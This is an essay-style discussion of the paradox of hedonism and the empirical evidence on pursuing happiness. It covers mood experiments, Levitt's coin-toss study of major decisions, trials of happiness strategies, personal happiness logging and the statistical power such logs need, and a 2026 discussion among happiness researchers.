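Sidgwick thought hedonists could guard against this danger by sometimes putting the goal of maximizing their lifetime pleasure out of mind and becoming absorbed in other things. He didn't expect this to be difficult, because people often forget their original goals. For example, someone who starts saving money to live comfortably may become so intent on saving that they live in discomfort. The one exception he allowed was the special joy some people find in complete self-sacrifice, which hedonists can't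 have because nobody can both aim to secure their own happiness and be truly willing to lose it. But he considered this joy too rare for its loss to count heavily against hedonism.

In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist", who uses happiness as the standard for judging a life but doesn't always aim at it. Such a person might spend an afternoon helping a friend move house without asking whether it will make them happier. But they would change their way of life if they came to think it was making them unhappy overall.

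The paradox is an argument against aiming at happiness, not against judging choices by it. Many people with insomnia find that trying to sleep keeps them awake, so a doctor may advise them to stop trying but still judge the advice by how much they sleep. Likewise, if people become happier by thinking about other things, a hedonist should recommend that. The paradox also depends on happiness being worth having, since otherwise it wouldn't matter that people who chase it end up with less.

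A friend of Railton's hedonist might still be hurt to learn that the hedonist would stop helping if the friendship no longer contributed to a happy life. But this is a moral objection to using happiness as the standard, and it would apply even if doing so made the hedonist very happy.

Someone who chooses between two jobs by predicted wellbeing needs to aim at happiness only briefly. They can compare the scores one evening, choose, and then think about the work. Pursuing happiness risks undermining it if they check every day whether their wellbeing in the new job has reached the 7 they expected.

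### Trying to feel happy

In their 2003 chapter *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tested the paradox with Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*. They chose it because its discordant music is neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. One group only listened, a second tried to feel as happy as possible, a third moved a slider throughout to show how happy they felt, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after the music. Using the slider lowered people's happiness ratings, while trying to be happy mainly lowered their mood ratings.

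Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary and offer another explanation for the first result. People who hadn't been monitoring their feelings may have assumed afterwards that the music had cheered them up, while those with the slider knew it hadn't. In that case, monitoring would have made the reports more accurate without making anyone less happy.

The choice of music also seems to matter. In 2013 Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon ran a similar experiment in which some people listened to Stravinsky and others to cheerful music by Aaron Copland. Trying to feel happier improved people's mood only if they heard Copland. In a second experiment, people who tried to become happier while listening to cheerful music over two weeks gained more happiness than people who only listened. Trying to be happier may therefore backfire mainly when people find little to enjoy in the activity.

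Schooler and colleagues also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999, and afterwards asked how it had gone. Of these people, 83% enjoyed it less than they had expected. Enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale for people who had planned a big party, 1.6 for those who had planned a small celebration, and 0.9 for those who had planned none.

These figures measure how far the night fell short of people's expectations, not how much they enjoyed it. If those planning a big party had expected an 8 and those with no plans a 5, their actual enjoyment would have been 5.6 and 4.1, so the party would still have been the better choice. The chapter's own analysis also links higher expectations to more enjoyment. Each extra point of expected enjoyment increased the shortfall by 0.82 points, so actual enjoyment still rose by 0.18 points. The time people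 planned to spend on the celebration gives the paradox better support. Among people with the same expectations, those who planned to spend more time on it enjoyed it less, though some of them may have been hosts, who have work to do that guests don't.

### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, proposed a reason why wanting happiness might backfire. A student who badly wants high grades sets a high standard and may be disappointed with a B, but the disappointment doesn't lower the grade. Someone who badly wants to be happy also sets a high standard, but disappointment at falling short makes them less happy. The researchers expected this mainly in pleasant situations, because people in unpleasant ones can blame their circumstances.

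To test this, they gave 69 young women a fake newspaper article. One version claimed that people who make themselves happier are more successful, healthier and more popular. The other made the same claims about people who make accurate judgements. The women then watched a two-minute film of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read about happiness felt less good and were more disappointed in their feelings (3.1 against 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 9). They also rated two abstract shapes lower, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of mood. The article made no clear difference to women who saw the sad film.

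Only 35 women saw the happy film, and the effects of the two versions of the article differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. That is a large difference for one short article to produce, and the early experiments on mood and life satisfaction give reason to be cautious about large effects in small samples. The main measure also divides positive feeling by negative feeling, which makes it very sensitive to slight discomfort. A woman who rated her positive feelings 7 and her negative feelings 1.2 would score 5.8. If her negative feelings rose to 1.6 and her positive feelings stayed the same, her score would fall to 4.4.

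Mauss and colleagues also surveyed 59 women in Denver. Among those under little stress, the women who valued happiness more were less satisfied with life and had more symptoms of depression. There was no such relationship among those under a lot of stress. However, one of the seven statements that measured valuing happiness was "I would like to be happier than I generally am," which unhappy people have an obvious reason to agree with.

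Later surveys give mixed results. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* reports that Spanish women who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but it found no clear relationship between valuing happiness and the other two measures of wellbeing. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research by Brett Ford and others that linked valuing happiness to lower wellbeing among American students but higher wellbeing among students in Japan and Taiwan. Ford suggests that East Asian students see happiness as something shared with other people, so those who want it spend more time with friends and family. Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues (2024), in *How to be happy from east to west*, similarly link higher wellbeing to pursuing happiness in a sociable and flexible way.

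*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful explanation for the mixed results. Using data from 1,815 people, the researchers found that the 2011 scale combines two attitudes. Some statements express aspiration, such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me." Others express concern, such as suspecting that something must be wrong with you if you aren't happy. The researchers dropped the statement about wanting to be happier and added two about concern, including "If I don't feel happy, I worry about it."

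Concern about happiness correlated at −.44 with a combined measure of life satisfaction, psychological wellbeing and freedom from depression, while aspiration correlated at only −.05. Among people who were equally concerned about their happiness, those with higher aspirations had higher wellbeing.

Zerwas and colleagues then asked 159 women to keep a diary for eight days, recording the best event of each day and how they felt about their reaction to it. Women who were more concerned about happiness were more often disappointed or otherwise unhappy with how they had felt. For instance, a person might enjoy a birthday dinner but keep asking themselves why they aren't enjoying it more. Women who responded to their feelings this way more often tended to have lower wellbeing six months later, even after the researchers controlled for how much the women worried in general.

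These results don't prove that concern makes people unhappy. Unhappy people have more reason to worry about their happiness, and the researchers didn't test whether concern predicted a change in wellbeing over the six months. Still, the results fit Sidgwick's distinction well. One of the aspiration statements is that things in life matter only to the extent that they affect one's own happiness, which is very close to using happiness as the standard for everything. People with high aspirations were no worse off on average, but people who kept judging their feelings had lower wellbeing.

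People can also pursue happiness by arranging their days around things they are likely to enjoy, which psychologists call prioritizing positivity. The replication study *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* supports this approach over placing a high value on happiness. Someone who prioritizes positivity might schedule weekly tennis and focus on the game while playing.

### Letting a coin decide

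Researchers can't order people to resign or get divorced, but Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, randomised advice on such decisions by inviting undecided people to toss a virtual coin on a website. They chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and the toss assigned them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long. Over about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt asked people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10 before the toss, and again two and six months later.

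After two months, 63% of people had done what the coin said across all questions, and 56% had on important ones, compared with about 50% if the coin had made no difference. For important decisions, heads (the advice to change) raised the share of people who changed by about 11 percentage points.

People who made an important change were about one point happier six months later than people who didn't, but this comparison is unreliable. Someone with a good offer from another company is more likely to resign and also more likely to be happy afterwards. The coin avoids this problem because chance decides who gets heads. Levitt therefore estimated the effect of changing as

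effect = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The division is necessary because most people would have done the same thing whatever the coin said. For important decisions, the estimates imply that people who got heads were about 0.241 points happier after six months. Dividing by 0.112, the coin's effect on the share who changed, gives 2.15 points. The results for some of the individual decisions were:

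| Decision | Coin's effect on the share who changed | Estimated effect of changing on happiness | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Ending a relationship | 16 points | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Going back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Having a child | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

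After two months, the effect of important changes was smaller and could have been zero. Minor changes, such as growing a beard or joining a gym, had no clear effect at either time. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), adds that people whose coin toss came up in favor of an important change were also more satisfied with their decision.

The estimates for particular decisions are very imprecise. The range for quitting a job goes up to 9.7 points, although nobody can gain more than nine on a scale from 1 to 10. About 900 people who were deciding whether to quit answered the six-month survey, and the coin changed the behaviour of about 7% of them, so the estimate depends on what happened to roughly 60 people. It is reasonable to conclude that quitting made these people happier, but not that it made them five points happier.

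The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited most of them through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. All of them were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. The findings also apply only to people undecided enough for the coin to affect their choice, so they are not evidence that a happily married person should leave their spouse.

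Self-report causes further problems. People who resigned and regretted it might avoid the follow-up survey or pretend to be happy. Levitt could check this for some participants, because about 30% had named a friend or relative who answered questions about them. According to these friends and relatives, people who had made a change and were happy were especially likely to return the survey. That would exaggerate the happiness gap in a simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't. It would distort the coin-based estimate much less, and Levitt found no sign that happy people were more likely to respond after heads than after tails. Friends' and relatives' ratings of happiness gave similar results for the simple comparison, but there were too few of them to check the coin-based estimate.

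The formula also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do, and friends can't detect whether this assumption is wrong. Being told to stay in a bad job may itself be depressing for someone who had secretly hoped for heads. If it lowered happiness by just 0.1 points, dividing by 0.112 would produce a false benefit of 0.9 points from changing.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about large changes. If they judged difficult decisions correctly, people on the borderline should be about equally happy on average whichever option they took. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends that people who can't decide choose the change.

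This assumes that people were trying to choose whatever would make them happiest. Surveys of choices and predictions show that people often care about other things. Someone may hesitate to end a relationship because it would hurt their partner, whose happiness the study didn't measure. If they leave and are happier six months later, that doesn't necessarily mean they were too cautious, because they may have known that leaving would be better for them and worse for their partner.

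Under Levitt's rule, someone who can't decide between the two jobs should switch to the one they don't have, whether that is the $140,000 job or the one with more sleep. People in different jobs get opposite advice because the rule is meant to correct for a reluctance to change and doesn't take sleep or pay into account. It is a sensible tie-breaker when the person can reverse the change and their only reason for staying is that they already have the job. Having a child because of the rule would be unwise, since nobody can undo that decision and the study found no clear benefit from it.

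### Trials of happiness strategies

Most advice about happiness concerns smaller changes, such as keeping a gratitude diary. According to *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?*, researchers have rejected most doubts about whether people can raise their own happiness, including the worry that trying to be happier is self-defeating. But there is less evidence for particular techniques than their popularity suggests.

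In 2023 Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the five strategies that news articles recommend most often: expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, practising mindfulness and spending time in nature. They looked for experiments with large samples and preregistration, meaning that the researchers committed to a method of analysis before seeing the data. Otherwise, researchers can try many analyses and publish the one that worked. Folk and Dunn included only 57 studies from the enormous literature on these strategies. They found reasonable evidence that expressing gratitude and talking to other people improve mood for a short time, and much less evidence for the other three strategies.

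A shortage of good trials doesn't show that a strategy fails. Exercise has other benefits, and a person who feels better after a run has no reason to stop. Folk and Dunn argue that most earlier experiments were too small, or too flexible in their analysis, to establish how much the average person would gain.

Their wider review of preregistered experiments in 2024 found little support for random acts of kindness, but more for being sociable and for giving money to poor people. In one experiment, Ryan Dwyer and Dunn studied 300 people in seven countries, 200 of whom received $10,000 each from anonymous donors. The recipients became happier than the others, and those with low incomes gained the most.

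More recent trials are larger but not always more informative. The Big Joy Project, which published results in 2025, gave more than 17,000 people a short activity each day for a week. They reported higher wellbeing at the end, but the project had no control group, so the activities may not have caused the improvement. People may sign up for a happiness programme during a bad week and feel better a week later anyway, or report an improvement because they expect one.

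Folk and Dunn's first review covered affect and life satisfaction, so it can't show whether strategies that make people feel better also make life seem more meaningful. Laura King's experiments suggest that a good mood can raise people's sense of meaning for a while. There is less evidence for a lasting effect, which would be more valuable.

In an experiment Veronika Huta and Richard Ryan reported in 2010, some students added something pleasant to each day for ten days, such as sleeping late or playing a game, while others added something they considered worthwhile, such as helping a friend or studying. Those who added pleasant activities benefited more at first. Three months later, those who had added worthwhile ones were doing better, and were more likely to feel inspired and part of something larger than themselves. This was a single experiment, and the students knew what kind of activity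 they were supposed to add. If the result holds up, someone who tries a new activity for ten days and records only their mood could drop it before its main benefit appears.

Helping others may improve both affect and the sense of meaning. In a six-week experiment by Katherine Nelson and colleagues (2016), people who did kind things for others gained more on a broad measure of flourishing, which includes feelings and purpose, than people who treated themselves. Their positive feelings partly explained the gain. This result is more encouraging than Folk and Dunn's conclusion about acts of kindness but doesn't refute it, because a broad score can rise without much change in happiness.

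Some trials try to raise the sense of meaning first. In 2015 William Breitbart and colleagues reported a trial of 253 patients with advanced cancer. Half attended eight weekly group sessions based on Viktor Frankl's ideas, and half attended an ordinary support group. The first group gained more on a measure that includes the sense of meaning, and their depression and hopelessness fell further, but their anxiety did not. People who are dying may need help with meaning more than most, so the same sessions might not help healthy people as much.

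## People who steer their own lives by happiness data

Trials measure a group's average response, and an individual may respond quite differently. Some people have recorded their own happiness for years to find out what works for them.

### What long-running trackers recorded

Jeff Kaufman began logging his happiness in October 2013 because he didn't trust his memory. In *Happiness Logging* (2013), he cites the cold-water experiment and argues that people already arrange their lives around what they remember enjoying, and that a record of feelings at random moments could correct for what memory leaves out. A phone app prompted him at unpredictable times to enter a number for his happiness and record where he was, what he was doing and who he was with.

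In *Happiness Logging: One Year In* (2014), Kaufman thought he was getting worse at rating his happiness. He tended to remember that he usually gave a 6 in that sort of situation and enter another 6, instead of asking himself how he felt. A habit like this makes ratings look more consistent than the feelings behind them. He had also switched off the prompts at night, so once he had a baby the log missed the times he was awake at 4am, which he enjoyed much less than average. Recording that he was unhappy also made him dwell on it, when he would normally have thought about something else.

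Kaufman still said he would rather spend time in situations he rated higher, but he had come to trust surveys of momentary happiness less. He stopped rating his happiness in March 2015 because the prompts annoyed him.

Alejandro Cencerrado has been rating his days for much longer. Every night from the age of 18, he asked himself whether he would like the day to happen again tomorrow. If so, he gave it more than 5 out of 10, and if not, less than 5. This gives his scale a neutral point with a definite meaning, which mood ratings usually lack. By the time the website Tracking Happiness interviewed him, he had rated 4,920 days and was working as an analyst at the Happiness Research Institute in Copenhagen.

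He originally planned to write down what made him happy and repeat it. He says this failed because he got used to things. Volunteering, meditating and trying to be more generous lifted his ratings for a few weeks at most, and nothing kept them above his usual level for more than a few months. Rescaling could explain some of this, since what he would want to repeat may have changed too. He concluded that the quality of his relationships mattered most. His worst period was five lonely months after he emigrated from Spain, and one of his best was a year and a half at a company where he had many friends. He also noticed that he and his girlfriend argued in a regular cycle, but knowing this had not shown him how to prevent the arguments. After sixteen years of ratings, he published the book *In Defense of Unhappiness* (2022).

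Hugo Huijer, who founded Tracking Happiness, used his own daily happiness ratings to build a model that predicts his happiness. Over 1,809 days his ratings averaged 7.79 out of 10, and each day he noted what had influenced his happiness. The model divided the difference between each day's rating and his average equally among that day's influences. By this method, seeing friends added an average of 0.11 points, work subtracted 0.05 and being ill subtracted 0.60. The model's predictions correlated at .61 with his actual ratings.

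That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Huijer chose the influences after he knew how the day had gone. He noted "work" only when it had made a day noticeably better or worse, so he can't use the model to predict what a day at work will be like. He also tested the model on the same days he had used to build it. Huijer admitted he could not think of a practical use for it and called it a fun experiment.

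Collecting more data doesn't solve this kind of problem. In *How I put my whole life into a single database*, Krause describes tracking over 100 kinds of data, partly to learn how sleep and different cities affected his happiness. On days when he had slept more than eight and a half hours, he had 24% less energy and was 60% more likely to have a headache. Krause attributes this to normally limiting himself to eight hours and sleeping longer when he is unwell. If he is right, these figures don't give someone choosing between the two jobs a reason to accept the shorter nights. According to FlowingData's *Personal life dashboard* (2022), Krause decided after three years that the project had not been worth the time, because he had expected to learn many more surprising things.

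Others find their records useful even when they reveal nothing surprising. Kulkarni, who kept a happiness journal, already knew that good conversations made for good days, but found the data a helpful reminder to call family in India and plan weekend trips. Upworthy's *Man has recorded his mood every 15 minutes for 7 years* profiles Kevin Sandler, who continues because he still hopes to find a formula for his happiness.

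### How many days it takes to detect a change

Years of ratings produce few firm discoveries partly because people's happiness varies so much from day to day. Suppose someone's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and they want to know whether a new job has raised their average by 0.3 points. The number of days they need to record before the change, and again after it, is about

days = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change)²

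The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the person an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). The result is 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 390 days before the change and 390 after.

This assumes that each day is independent of the last, but a bad day often follows another bad day, so a new rating partly repeats old information. If each day's rating correlates at .3 with the previous day's, the person has to multiply the number of days by (1 + .3) ÷ (1 − .3), or 1.86. They would then need about 730 days, or two years on each side of the change. Larger changes take much less time to detect:

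| True change in average rating | Days needed before and after, if days are independent | Days needed before and after, if neighbouring days correlate at .3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 390 | 730 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 260 |
| 1.0 | 35 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 29 |

Huijer's ratings suggest that these assumptions are realistic, if slightly pessimistic. He published every rating for February 2015, when he had a gruelling engineering job in Kuwait. They had a standard deviation of about 1.1, and neighbouring days correlated at about .3. With that much variation, he would need more than a year of ratings on each side of a change to detect a difference of 0.3. But his ratings averaged 6.3 over the first 20 days of the month and 7.6 in the week after he flew home. A change that large would usually be detectable with about three weeks of ratings on each side, but he already knew without statistics that he had hated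 Kuwait.

A log is therefore least informative about the small changes for which people most need one. Even four years of careful ratings would not show that the job caused a rise of 0.3, because the person might also have moved house, had a child or recovered from an illness. The result would also come two years after they took the job. For a one-time decision, they would usually learn more by asking people who have already made the same choice.

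### Choices a person can randomise

Someone who makes the same choice repeatedly can learn much more, because they can leave it to chance. If they toss a coin each morning to decide whether to go for a run, good and bad spells will tend to fall equally on days with and without a run, so the correlation between neighbouring days no longer adds to the number of days they need. They can do better still by grouping the days into neighbouring pairs and tossing a coin to decide which day of each pair to run. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so comparing the two days in each pair would detect an effect of 0.3 points with about 275 pairs, and an effect of one point with about 25.

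*Decaf vs. regular coffee blinded experiment* (2020) describes a trial of this kind. For two weeks the author drank one cup each morning without knowing whether it contained caffeine, and rated mood and alertness during the day. Two decaf days in a row caused withdrawal headaches, which revealed what the author was drinking and also meant that one day's coffee was affecting the next day's mood. With only seven days of each drink and a standard deviation of 1.5, the trial was also too short to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 2.2 points, roughly the difference between a 5 and a 7.

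Most experienced self-experimenters are modest about what they can find. One, commenting on the LessWrong post *Probably you won't be able to perform a data driven habit*, writes that calculating statistical power in advance is "always disappointing", even for a roughly 150-day experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen found a small, uncertain effect on productivity in a blinded trial of morning caffeine pills (*Caffeine wakeup experiment*). Branwen discusses repeated null results and the reasons for largely giving up such experiments in *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (van Nostrand and Branwen, 2026).

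Seth Roberts is the best-known exception. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of my self-experimentation* (2010), he claims to have found, over 12 years, new ways to improve his mood, sleep and weight. He says that most data help a little and a tiny fraction help a lot, which is compatible with the calculations above if he tested many ideas and a few had large effects. But anyone who tests many ideas will also find some that seem to work by chance, and people whose experiments fail have less reason to write about them. Repeating a successful experiment is the way to tell whether the effect was real.

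The person choosing between the two jobs can't randomise the choice itself, but they could randomise their sleep before deciding. Each fortnight, they might toss a coin to decide which week to sleep six hours a night and which week to sleep seven and a half. Whole weeks are better than single nights because tiredness builds up. On the same assumptions about daily ratings, they would need about ten weeks of each to detect a one-point difference. That would mean ten weeks of short nights, compared with years if they took the job and regretted it. They would know how long they had slept, so their expectations might affect the ratings, and ten separate weeks of short nights can't show what five years would be like.

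### When the score becomes the target

These trackers mostly wanted to learn what affected their happiness. A log becomes less trustworthy when its owner tries to raise the numbers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

The easiest way to raise a score is to rate generously. Suppose a person could rate two days in five as either a 6 or a 7, and used to split them evenly. If they resolve to have a happier year and start calling all of these days a 7, their average rises by 0.2 points although they feel no different, and nobody else can catch the error. Kaufman noticed a related temptation to use his ratings to send a message to people nearby who tried to see them, so he decided to keep each rating private while he made it. Someone who shares a log with a partner has the same reason to keep ratings private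 while making them, since a 4 on the day of the partner's birthday dinner may start an argument.

People can also lower their standards, which is a gradual form of automaximisation. Written descriptions of each number make this harder and also help against rescaling. The programmer in Practicing Ruby's *Exploratory data analysis* defined a 9 as having no desire to change anything about the current experience. But a person could still reach a 9 by giving up on things they used to want.

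Even honest ratings can mislead people into dropping hard projects whose rewards come late. The film-maker Matt D'Avella never gave a positive rating to a day with more than ten hours of work, and he had no negative days during a month off, according to Entrepreneur's *Tracking Your Mood Daily*. Quantified Self's *Konstantin Augemberg on Tracking Happiness* reports that Augemberg was less happy when he spent time on work or fitness, but happier when he felt healthy and had a sense of purpose. If he had cut the activities that went with lower happiness, he might have stopped exercising and lost some of the health that went with higher happiness.

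This bias is made worse because small changes take longer to detect than large ones. Suppose writing a book lowers a person's average from 7 to 6 for a year, and having written it raises their average to 7.3 for the next ten years. They lose 12 point-months during the year of writing and gain 36 (0.3 × 120) afterward. But they could detect the drop after about two months of writing, while the later gain would take two years to detect. Someone who follows the log would therefore abandon the book early. Cencerrado's move to Denmark followed a similar pattern. If he had acted on his ratings from the first five months, he would have gone home to Spain and missed the Danish summers, which he came to enjoy more than Spanish ones.

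People can guard against this by deciding before they start a project when they will review it, and ignoring the daily score until then unless it falls to a level that worries them. It also helps to rate separately how worthwhile the day's work was, as in the example of television and homework.

### Thirteen happiness researchers on their own lives

In January 2026 thirteen people joined a three-hour video call to discuss how happiness researchers have used the evidence in their own lives. Säde Stenlund, Kelsey O'Connor and Lara Aknin published an account of the call in the *Journal of Happiness Studies*. The participants included Martin Seligman, Sonja Lyubomirsky, Richard Layard and Robert Waldinger. Others spoke for founders of the field who had died, including Daniel Kahneman and Ed Diener.

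Good relationships were the most prominent theme. In *What have happiness researchers themselves learned about living a happy life?*, De Bruyckere (2026) reports that Waldinger, who leads a Harvard study that has followed people for decades, described deliberately working less to spend more time with the people who matter to him. Lyubomirsky had been sceptical about expressing gratitude but started sending friends grateful messages more often. The participants also talked about having enough money, looking after their health, doing meaningful work and living in a way that suited them. For some, the research only confirmed what they had learned growing up.

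This is testimony from well-informed people, not a test of what makes anyone happy. The organisers invited people they knew or considered pioneers, and three of the paper's authors took part in the call, according to StudyFinds' *Did Studying Joy Make Them Happier?* (2026). Participants knew the organisers were recording them, and a researcher who has spent decades publishing evidence that relationships matter would find it awkward to say that seeing more of their family had made no difference. Nobody compared Waldinger's happiness before and after he cut his hours. The organisers also recognised that naturally happy people may be drawn to the subject.

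Some news coverage makes the paper sound like stronger evidence than it is. Laws (2026), in *Want to be happier?*, writes that experts gathered 600 years of research, but that figure is the combined length of the participants' careers. Laws also reports that about 10% of happiness comes from circumstances and 40% from how people choose to spend their time, percentages that a conversation between thirteen people could not establish.

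The testimony is better evidence that people can act on research findings than that doing so makes them happier. Knowing the findings is not enough to make someone happy. Christopher Boyce was, by his own account, an unhappy happiness expert when he left academia and spent 18 months cycling from Britain to Bhutan. In *I was a happiness researcher*, he describes the journey as one of the experiences that most raised his happiness and says it let him make happiness central to his decisions. But he is one person describing a choice he is proud of, and most people could not take 18 months off.

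The pioneers' lives also don't support a simple rule to work less and socialise more. One of them worked for thirty years after retirement without a salary, and another sent out research instructions on the morning of the day he died. They might have been happier with more free time, but their work gave their lives meaning and many of their friends were colleagues. Anyone who wonders whether more company would suit them can test it by pairing up their free evenings and tossing a coin to decide which evening in each pair to spend with a friend. Twenty-five pairs should be enough to detect a one-point difference.
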